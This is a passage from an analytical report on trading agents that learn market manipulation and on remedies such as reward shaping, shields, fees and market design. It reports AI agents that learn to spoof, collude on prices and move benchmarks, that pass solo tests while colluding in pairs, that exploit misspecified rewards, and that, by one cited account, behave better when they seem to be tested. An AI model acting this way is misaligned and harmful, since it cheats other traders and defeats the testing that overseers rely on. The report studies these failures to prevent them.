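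| Learner with shaped reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
| Learner with reranked actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. They also avoided the unguided agent's rare but very large losses. He reports each agent's average score but not how often it spoofed. For a rough estimate, suppose every spoofing sequence scored 0.842, the fixed spoofing policy's average, and every other sequence scored 0. The unguided agent would then have spoofed in about 90% of its sequences, the agent with the shaped reward in 9%, and the agent with reranked actions in 5%.

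The order-book traders' losses can be measured without the recogniser. Shaping reduced them by 89%, but they were still about 60 times as large as under the honest policy. The agent may have continued to spoof occasionally, or found another way to mislead these traders that the recogniser missed. A more innocent possibility is that the traders misread large bids that the agent was willing to have filled. Byrd used the same recogniser to guide the agents and to judge them, so its scores cannot show which explanation is right. A second recogniser, trained on different spoofers, would provide a better test.

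The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The unguided agent's profit and the traders' losses in the table come from tests with bids of 2,500 shares, and Byrd does not state the guided agents' order size separately. With bids of 750 shares, the unguided agent cost the order-book traders only about $1.0 million. Its profit was highest, at $120,997, with bids of 1,500 shares. The agent with the shaped reward earned about a third of the unguided agent's profit in the table, but only a sixth of the unguided agent's highest profit.

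Warlick (2024), a student of Byrd's, later repeated the unguided experiment with a deep Q-network. *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* reports that this agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but often learned to profit without spoofing. Warlick suggests that the network could infer more about the market, such as the market maker's patterns. His short summary doesn't say how often each outcome occurred. He also found that detecting spoofing takes much more computation when several agents cooperate through separate connections to the exchange, because a recogniser may have to examine many combinations of agents. A firm that knows which agents it owns could reduce this problem by scoring their orders together.

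### How large the penalty must be

A designer could instead subtract a penalty equal to some weight w times the recogniser's score. Suppose spoofing earns 120 and has a score of 0.9, while honest trading earns 100 and has a score of 0.1. Honest trading gives the higher reward when

100 − 0.1w > 120 − 0.9w

which means that w must exceed 25. Now suppose the agent finds a variant of spoofing that also earns 120 but has a score of only 0.2. To deter it, w must exceed 200. The table compares two weights with Byrd's method of multiplying the profit by 1 − score.

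| Strategy | Profit | Score | Reward at w = 26 | Reward at w = 201 | Byrd's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 120 | 0.9 | 96.6 | −60.9 | 12 |
| Honest trading | 100 | 0.1 | 97.4 | 79.9 | 90 |
| Spoofing variant | 120 | 0.2 | 114.8 | 79.8 | 96 |

The smaller weight and Byrd's method both deter ordinary spoofing but leave the variant as the best strategy. The larger weight deters both ordinary spoofing and the variant, but it reduces the reward for honest trading to about 80. The firm still makes 100 in money because the penalty exists only in the agent's reward. However, the agent will now pass up some worthwhile trades. For example, an honest trade that earns 15 with a score of 0.1 has a reward of about −5.

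If the variant's score were 0.1, the same as honest trading, no penalty weight would deter the agent from using it. The penalty therefore protects the market only as far as the recogniser generalises to forms of manipulation it was not trained on. Manipulators may also adapt to a recogniser, so its accuracy on past cases can overstate how well it will work later. Byrd recommends using several recognisers together and suggests that regulators could encourage or require firms to do this. It might also help a firm show that it had taken care if its agent broke the rules.

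### Removing actions

Byrd also trained an agent that could only buy immediately, sell its holding or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could neither post an offer below the current price nor cancel one. Its recogniser score was practically zero, but this proves little because the agent could not cancel orders. The order-book traders' losses are better evidence. They lost about $14,000 a day, close to their loss under the honest policy.

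The agent still traded profitably, making $405 a day and losing money on only 5% of days. But it had to pay the spread on every trade and could never act as a market maker. The restriction also doesn't prevent manipulation that uses only completed trades, such as the round trip studied by Tsaknaki and colleagues or pushing up a benchmark.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint blocks an action only in circumstances where it would be harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls a program that does this a shield. It checks each action against a written rule, and it works with any learning algorithm because it needs only the agent's observations and actions. The tools in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculate the risk of every action in every state, then remove the actions that are too risky at each step of training. Unlike a penalty, a shield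 prevents a forbidden action no matter how much the action would earn.

Constraints can also be built into training, so that the agent follows them without a shield. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) tested this on portfolio limits, such as a cap on how much of a fund may be in one asset. In tests where nothing blocked the agents' trades, agents trained without constraints or penalties broke the limits on 96% to 98% of days. An agent trained with a reward penalty broke them on 33.4% of days, and one trained with constraints on 4.8%. A simple fixed rule that spread the money as evenly as the limits allowed never broke them, and it earned more relative to its risk than any of the constrained agents.

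A workable rule against spoofing is hard to write, unlike a portfolio limit. Suppose a shield prevents an agent from selling while it has an open buy order more than ten times as large as the sale. This blocks a spoofer who bids for 2,000 shares to sell 100, and allows a market maker to quote equal amounts on both sides. But it also blocks an investor who really wants 2,000 shares and has to sell 100 to meet a payment. And it misses the market maker designed by Cartea and colleagues, because that agent's large order has already expired when it offers stock for sale.

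*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* says the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that if the model is imprecise, the shield may block so much that the agent cannot find its best policy. It also notes that a shield must account for everything other agents might do between two decisions, which would be difficult in a market with a thousand traders.

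*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists constraints that American and European rules already require of trading firms, including kill switches, surveillance and limits applied before an order reaches the market. A limit that checks each order separately cannot detect a manipulative sequence of individually acceptable orders. In the experiment by Nandi and colleagues, the language models did not spoof with or without controls, so the controls had no spoofing to stop.

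### Charging the agent for its price impact

A designer might instead penalise an agent for its own effect on the price. Order-execution agents already have such penalties, but their purpose is to reduce trading costs. The penalties can also work against that purpose. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that its impact penalty makes the reward negative at most steps, which should encourage the agent to finish early, and trading faster increases price impact.

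A charge that grows with the square of each trade reduces the profit from manipulation but never eliminates it while permanent impact is concave, because a squared cost becomes negligible for small enough trades. The temporary impact cost κv² in the model of Tsaknaki and colleagues has this form. In their market, doubling κ reduces the best purchase size for a two-speed plan by 54% and the profit by 57%. Multiplying κ by ten reduces the size by 92% and the profit by 94%.

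A fixed charge per unit doesn't have this weakness. In the same market, a charge of 0.0003 on every unit bought or sold would remove the profit from all such plans over 21 steps. But honest traders would pay it too. Someone who bought 1.4 units in twenty equal orders would pay 0.00042, about 14 times what temporary impact costs her.

A more precise charge would remove only the gain that an agent made by moving the price. Suppose two agents each buy 100 shares at an average of $10.05 and sell them at $10.20, earning $15. The first correctly predicted good news, and the second pushed up the price until trend followers joined in. The designer reruns each simulated day without the agent and calculates its reward as if it had sold at the price from the rerun. The price still rises to $10.20 without the first agent, but stays at $10.00 without the second. The first agent therefore keeps its $15,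 while the manipulator receives 100 × ($10.00 − $10.05) = −$5.

This reward would discourage spoofing and pump-and-dump schemes. If the designer also used the rerun's benchmark to value benchmark contracts, the reward would also discourage benchmark manipulation. Using the rerun's prices to value unsold stock would remove the false gains that a mark-to-market reward creates. An agent that traded honestly would lose little reward in principle, though the charge would be wrong wherever the simulated traders reacted differently from real ones. Nobody can rerun a real trading day, so an agent that kept learning after deployment would need an estimate instead.

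The existing execution penalties do not test this idea, because an agent that only has to buy cannot gain by raising the price. Byrd's simulated market would be a good place to try it, since the order-book traders' losses would show whether the agent was still misleading them.

### Changing the market's rules and fees

A firm that gives up profitable manipulation may lose business to a competitor that doesn't, but regulators and exchanges can change the incentives for all traders. In Cartea's (2020) model, a spoofer who is selling a holding places fewer misleading orders as the expected fine rises, and none when it is large enough. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found the same with their charge on each manipulative action. In both models the fine is part of the trader's objective from the start. A learning agent would respond only if its training included the fine, and including it again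 requires a way to recognise manipulation.

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* suggests fees that rise with a trader's ratio of cancelled to executed orders. The study did not test such fees, and its agents had no orders to cancel. Byrd's agent already paid a small fee for every request to the exchange and still learned to spoof, so a cancellation fee would have to be much larger to deter spoofing.

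A large cancellation fee could hurt market makers more than spoofers. A fee of just over $3 per cancellation would deter the spoofer who made an extra $3 by placing and cancelling an order for 2,000 shares. But a market maker who earns half of a three-cent spread makes only $1.50 on a trade of 100 shares. If she cancels ten orders for every one that trades, she would pay more than $30 in fees. A fee of 0.15 cents per cancelled share would still take the spoofer's $3, but it would also charge the market maker $1.50 for her ten cancelled orders of 100 shares, which is all she made on the trade. If market makers widened their quotes to recover the fee, spoofing could become more profitable, as it was in the thin markets that Gu and colleagues simulated.

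An exchange could also require orders to stay in the book for a minimum time, making it more likely that someone trades with a misleading order. Spoofing has almost no downside when this risk is small. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) includes the risk in its example of a spoof. The spoofer above gained $3 if her plan worked and lost $16 if a large seller arrived first, so she would lose money on average if the chance of a large seller arriving first exceeded 3/19, or about 16%. Honest market makers would face more risk too, because they could not immediately withdraw outdated prices when news arrived.

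Exchanges can also make spoofing harder by hiding part of the order book. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, simulated a market that conceals a set number of the best prices on each side. Spoofers often bid just below the best price, where others notice the order but it is unlikely to trade, and they can't judge that distance when the best prices are hidden. Wang and colleagues also designed spoofers that probe for the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk exceeded the gains. But hiding prices also deprives honest traders of useful information. In simulations without spoofing, traders who learned from the order book made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade. An agent that learned by trial and error might also find a response to the hidden prices that the researchers had not designed.

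Some cryptocurrency exchanges have no order book. Traders instead exchange assets with an automated market maker, a pool of two assets whose price depends only on how much of each it holds. Traders have no displayed orders to spoof, and selling an asset they have just bought moves the price back along the same path, apart from the effects of fees and other people's trades. Aldridge proves that, in her model of such a market, the direct effect of traders' own orders cancels out of their expected profit from a round trip.

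Agents can still profit from other traders' habits after fees. Suppose herd-followers are about to move the price by an expected 1.6%, and a round trip costs 0.5% in fees. An agent that trades with the herd expects to gain 1.1%, while one that trades against it expects to lose 2.1%. With a 2% fee, both would expect to lose money. A high enough uniform fee can therefore drive out agents that trade with the herd, but no uniform fee makes trading against the herd profitable.

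Aldridge finds that two separate measures work better. A fee on traders who accept quoted prices discourages trading with the herd, and a payment to market makers helps them stay in the market and absorb the herd's orders. Each trader she considers is too small to move the price alone, so the result does not cover a large trader who sets off the herd deliberately.

Regulators also need to know when to apply such measures, and volatility is a poor guide. In Aldridge's model, a market dominated by herd-followers can have the same volatility and trading volume as one dominated by contrarians, who trade against price movements. But when either group moves the price about as much as news does, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the herding market and 1.2 in the contrarian one.

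A simple test can distinguish the two markets by counting how often the price moves in the same direction twice in a row. If the traders' effect is a tenth as large as that of news, about 2,700 observations are enough to keep the chance of error below 5%. With hourly prices, that takes nearly four months, and learning agents may change their policies in that time.

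## What the results show about reward misspecification and multi-agent safety

When an agent learns to manipulate prices, its designer can change its reward or a regulator can change the rules of the market. Which of them has to act depends on what went wrong. The designers may have wanted lawful profit but rewarded any profit, in which case the reward was misspecified. Or the firm may have got exactly what it wanted, and the harm is an externality that falls on other traders.

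### Misspecification or externality

Suppose again that spoofing earns a firm 120 and honest trading earns it 100. Spoofing also costs other traders 50 and costs the firm an average of 30 in fines.

| | Spoofing | Honest trading |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before fines (the agent's reward) | 120 | 100 |
| Profit after expected fines (what the firm keeps) | 90 | 100 |
| Profit before fines, minus other traders' losses | 70 | 100 |

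The agent spoofs because its reward leaves out the fines. The firm would keep more money with an honest agent, so it has a financial reason to correct the reward. If the expected fine were only 10, the firm would keep 110 from spoofing and would have no financial reason to correct the reward, though other traders would still lose 50.

The law therefore helps determine whether manipulation is an externality or the result of a misspecified reward. If the expected fine is large enough, a reward based on profit before fines is misspecified, because the firm no longer wants to maximise that profit. Liability gives the firm a reason to redesign the reward, but the fine doesn't alter the agent's behaviour until someone includes it in the training.

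We can sort the experiments by whether a firm that cared nothing for other people, and that nobody could punish, would still want to change its agent's objective.

| Result | Who loses | Would such a firm change the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent buys to raise the valuation of its own holding | The firm, when it sells | Yes |
| Byrd's agent spoofs | Traders who rely on the order book | No |
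| The agent of Shearer and colleagues moves a benchmark | The other side of its contracts | No |
| The speculators of Dou and colleagues trade too little | Mostly investors who ignore the news | No |
| Vending-machine agents refuse refunds | Customers | Only if it loses enough later sales |

Byrd's experiment counts as misspecification only because he imagined a practitioner who wants to obey the law. The benchmark experiment is the clearest case of an externality, since the agent's reward is the firm's combined profit. Over-pruning fits neither reading well, because the reward measures what the firm wants but the agent fails to maximise it. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* doesn't help decide between the readings, because the agent's designers wanted it to manipulate the market.

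Regulators tend to describe the problem as misspecification. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial regulator, treats learned spoofing as a possible result of specification gaming, in which an agent meets its stated objective by exploiting a gap in how the designers defined success. The study recommends that firms be able to demonstrate that their safeguards still work after retraining. That is sensible for a firm that wants lawful profit, but a firm that is content with the manipulation will look for the least demanding demonstration that the regulator accepts.

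Breeden raises the possibility of putting public-policy goals into the agents' objectives. This would deal with the externality directly, but a firm that did it voluntarily would bear the whole cost while other traders received most of the benefit. The firm would probably need a rule that made its competitors do the same.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an error of scope that comes close to combining the two readings. A city that monitors traffic only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. A profit reward is similarly narrow because it measures the firm's account and no one else's. But the city is also responsible for its local streets, so it has made a mistake by its own standards, whereas a trading firm may not have.

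### Do more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more?

Pan and colleagues trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and blood sugar control. Each agent learned from a flawed substitute reward, and the researchers scored it on the reward they cared about. In one traffic task, they wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the cars behind it slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, leaving its passengers stuck. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway, which outnumbered the merging car, no longer had to slow down.

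Five of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested led to worse results on the true reward. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. Longer training and finer control over actions also reduced the true reward in the tasks where the team tried them, and better observations reduced it slightly. So a firm that finds no manipulation in a small version of its agent can't assume that a larger version will behave the same way.

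One exception to this pattern is the Atari game, in which Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. The true goal was to score points, and larger networks generally scored more because they flew better, although some agents exploited a bug that left the plane motionless at the start.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how optimisation amplifies a flaw. It concerns AI systems trained on people's preferences, and writes the reward as

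r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable an output really is, s is a feature that mistakenly raises the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. Training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r/λ) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

Suppose a trading agent manipulates the market 10% of the time before training. Honest trading has q = 1 and s = 0, while manipulation has q = 0 and s = 1. The table shows how often the agent manipulates after training.

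| Strength of optimisation | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (λ = 1) | 12% | 8% |
| Strong (λ = 0.1) | 45% | 1.5% |
| Very strong (λ = 0.05) | 86% | 0.2% |

With α = 0.4, the reward favours manipulation, so stronger optimisation produces more of it. The reward is still flawed at α = 0.6, but it favours honest trading, so stronger optimisation helps. This may be why greater capability did harm in some of the tasks Pan and colleagues studied and not in others. The formula does not account for whether an agent could discover the manipulation.

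In the market experiments too, greater capability can worsen some failures and reduce others. Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing can be optimal in their model, and when it is, an algorithm that learns better comes closer to spoofing. Planning agents learned to inflate prices together where simpler Q-learning agents did not. But over-pruning and the high prices set by the market makers that Colliard and colleagues studied came from poor learning, so more capable agents should compete harder. The evidence on spoofing is also mixed, since Warlick's deep Q-network often found a way to profit without spoofing where Byrd's simpler agent had spoofed.

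Removing a capability can also prevent harm. In Dou and colleagues' study, speculators stopped colluding at low noise when they could no longer see the last price, and Byrd's agent could not spoof without limit orders. A cleaner test of capability would keep Byrd's market and reward fixed and vary only the size of the agent's network.

The AFM reports that training a language model on a narrow task can cause wider misbehaviour, and that the effect appears stronger in more capable models. The later vending-machine test is consistent with this, since the model that finished with the most money also broke the most agreements. But the test compared only three models, and breaking a price-fixing agreement may benefit customers.

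### Agents that pass alone and do harm together

In the earlier example of a contract worth $112, two competing speculators would each buy 400 units, and the members of a cartel would each buy 300. A firm could have an agent that buys 300 units unless the price rises above $106.50. If the price goes above that, the agent buys 400 units in each of the next two periods, then goes back to 300.

The firm tests its agent against a scripted rival that always buys 400 units. In the first period the price reaches $107, so the agent punishes the rival by ordering the competitive 400 units in each of the next two periods, and the cycle then repeats. The agent therefore looks competitive two-thirds of the time. When paired with a copy of itself, the same agent buys 300 units in every period and the price never rises above $106. The test misses the collusion it was meant to find because an aggressive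 rival keeps triggering the punishment, during which the agent buys the competitive quantity.

Goldstein argues that analysing each algorithm in isolation is not enough, because each learns from an environment that includes the others. Firms may not even be testing individual algorithms well. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority found that firms' simulations focused on whether their algorithms worked properly, not on the risk of misconduct.

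*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Broadly, agents miscoordinate when they have compatible goals but get in each other's way, as when two spoofing market makers place large orders on opposite sides of the book. They are in conflict when each pursues its own interest and all end up worse off, as when both speculators in a bubble sell early. They collude when they cooperate at others' expense.

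In markets, the first two failures often protect everyone else. Opposing spoofs offset each other, and early selling makes bubbles smaller and less attractive to start. To speculators, ordinary competition is a failure to cooperate. A designer who trains agents to cooperate and counts higher joint rewards as success could therefore make a market less safe.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, among them selection pressures and destabilising dynamics. Selection can favour manipulation even if nobody wants it. A firm that compared Byrd's agents by profit alone would keep the unguided one, without knowing that it was a spoofer, and discard the one with the shaped reward, which earned only a third as much.

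The AFM gives a real example of destabilising dynamics from April 2025, when a false post claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the story. The AFM attributes this to trading models and other participants reacting together. The episode shows how fast a shared signal can move a market, but not how much of the movement came from algorithms, or whether any of them had learned to react that way. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024), Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England had warned in a 2024 speech of a worse possibility, that neural networks could learn the value of deliberately amplifying a shock.

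To test agents together, a regulator would need access to agents from rival firms and would need to know which orders come from agents. The AFM suggests that every agent able to place orders should have a named person or company responsible for it, and that any agent it creates should have the same regulatory status.

How agents coordinate also affects whether anyone can detect or prevent the coordination. The vending-machine agents could email one another, so an investigator would have messages to read, and cutting off the email might have prevented their price-fixing. Dou and colleagues' speculators could coordinate only through the price. An exchange cannot hide the price from its traders, and price records don't show why anyone traded.

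### How far the simulations carry over

Goldstein argues that algorithms, unlike human subjects, behave the same inside and outside a laboratory. This holds for a Q-table, which makes the same choice whenever it gets the same inputs. But a real market will supply different inputs, and if the price enters a range that never occurred in training, the table's entries for that range will still be at their initial values.

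The argument is weaker for language models. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life. If a model behaves better when it appears to be in a test, a simulation will understate how often it manipulates markets.

Most of the other doubts suggest that the simulations overstate the danger, but more for some strategies than others. Real traders, unlike Byrd's scripted ones, would adapt to a spoofer who cost them money, so the spoofer's profit would probably shrink. The benchmark result is more robust because the background traders gained from the manipulation and would have less reason to adapt.

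The effect of small sets of actions is harder to predict. An agent with more choices than Byrd or Dou and colleagues allowed would need longer to find a profitable manipulation, but it would also have more forms of manipulation to find. Pan and colleagues found that finer control led to lower true reward in the traffic simulation.

Because training takes so long, firms would have to train their agents in simulators, where the agents would learn the habits of the simulated traders. If an agent learned to spoof simulated traders that overreact to the order book, real traders might ignore its large orders or fill them.

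The simulations also leave out most of the controls used in real trading systems. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry-led Financial Markets Standards Board, describes price limits, caps on order size and limits on holdings that operate outside the AI model and check its output before it reaches the market. A tight cap on order size would obstruct a spoofer that needs to display 2,500 shares, but it wouldn't stop a trader from buying 100 shares at an inflated price to try to move a benchmark.

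Surveillance might catch some of what these limits miss, but its quality varies. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the 2025 review, certain firms had not invested enough in it, and compliance staff lacked oversight of trading controls. The AFM adds that complex algorithms may randomise their timing, spread their orders across exchanges or adapt to monitoring, which makes patterns harder to detect. Adding surveillance to a simulator could therefore reduce manipulation or just change its form. Researchers could test which by fining the agent during training whenever a realistic detector raised an alert.

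### What trades in real markets in late 2026

Learning algorithms are common in trading, but autonomous ones seem to be rare among regulated firms. The AFM says that machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading, citing its own 2023 study, but that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not. The FMSB found that firms mostly use AI in small parts of larger systems, for example to forecast prices or measure how easily an asset can be traded. It reports that human traders can still intervene, that firms are not understood to use generative AI directly for trading, and that AI systems do not yet trade autonomously with each other.

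The FMSB based its review on discussions with its own members, who have an interest in appearing to be in control. Breeden cites that review for her statement that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, so her statement is not independent confirmation. The AFM's assessment is better support. Practitioners were still sceptical in November, when St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

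A learning algorithm can manipulate a market even when a human makes the decision to trade. Suppose a trader decides to sell 10,000 shares and lets an algorithm choose the orders. If the algorithm may only sell, it can't place a misleading buy order. If it may also place and cancel buy orders, it could learn to spoof to get a better price, and the trader would see only that the sale had gone well. In this case, the algorithm's permitted actions matter more than whether a person made the original decision.

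Private individuals are harder to count. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building a system that trades on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. He cites reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one such market, are bots, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. These figures are second-hand, and a bot may follow fixed rules.

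Many of these agents are also prompted language models that don't learn from their profits the way Byrd's or Dou's agents did. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer who tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude with $100,000 of simulated money. The agent kept choosing large, stable companies, and he repeatedly had to push it towards riskier trades. The model's earlier training had made it cautious, but he could override much of that caution.

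All the experiments that report learned manipulation took place in simulations, not real markets. The AFM's warning about spoofing by self-learning algorithms is also based on academic research. The AFM's example of specification gaming is a boat-racing game in which the agent drove in circles to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race.

A real case of learned manipulation could easily go unrecognised. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. An exchange's records would show that a program had placed and cancelled misleading orders, but not whether someone had written that strategy or the program had learned it. To tell the difference, investigators would need the program's training history and a record of changes to its objective, both of which the AFM wants firms to keep.
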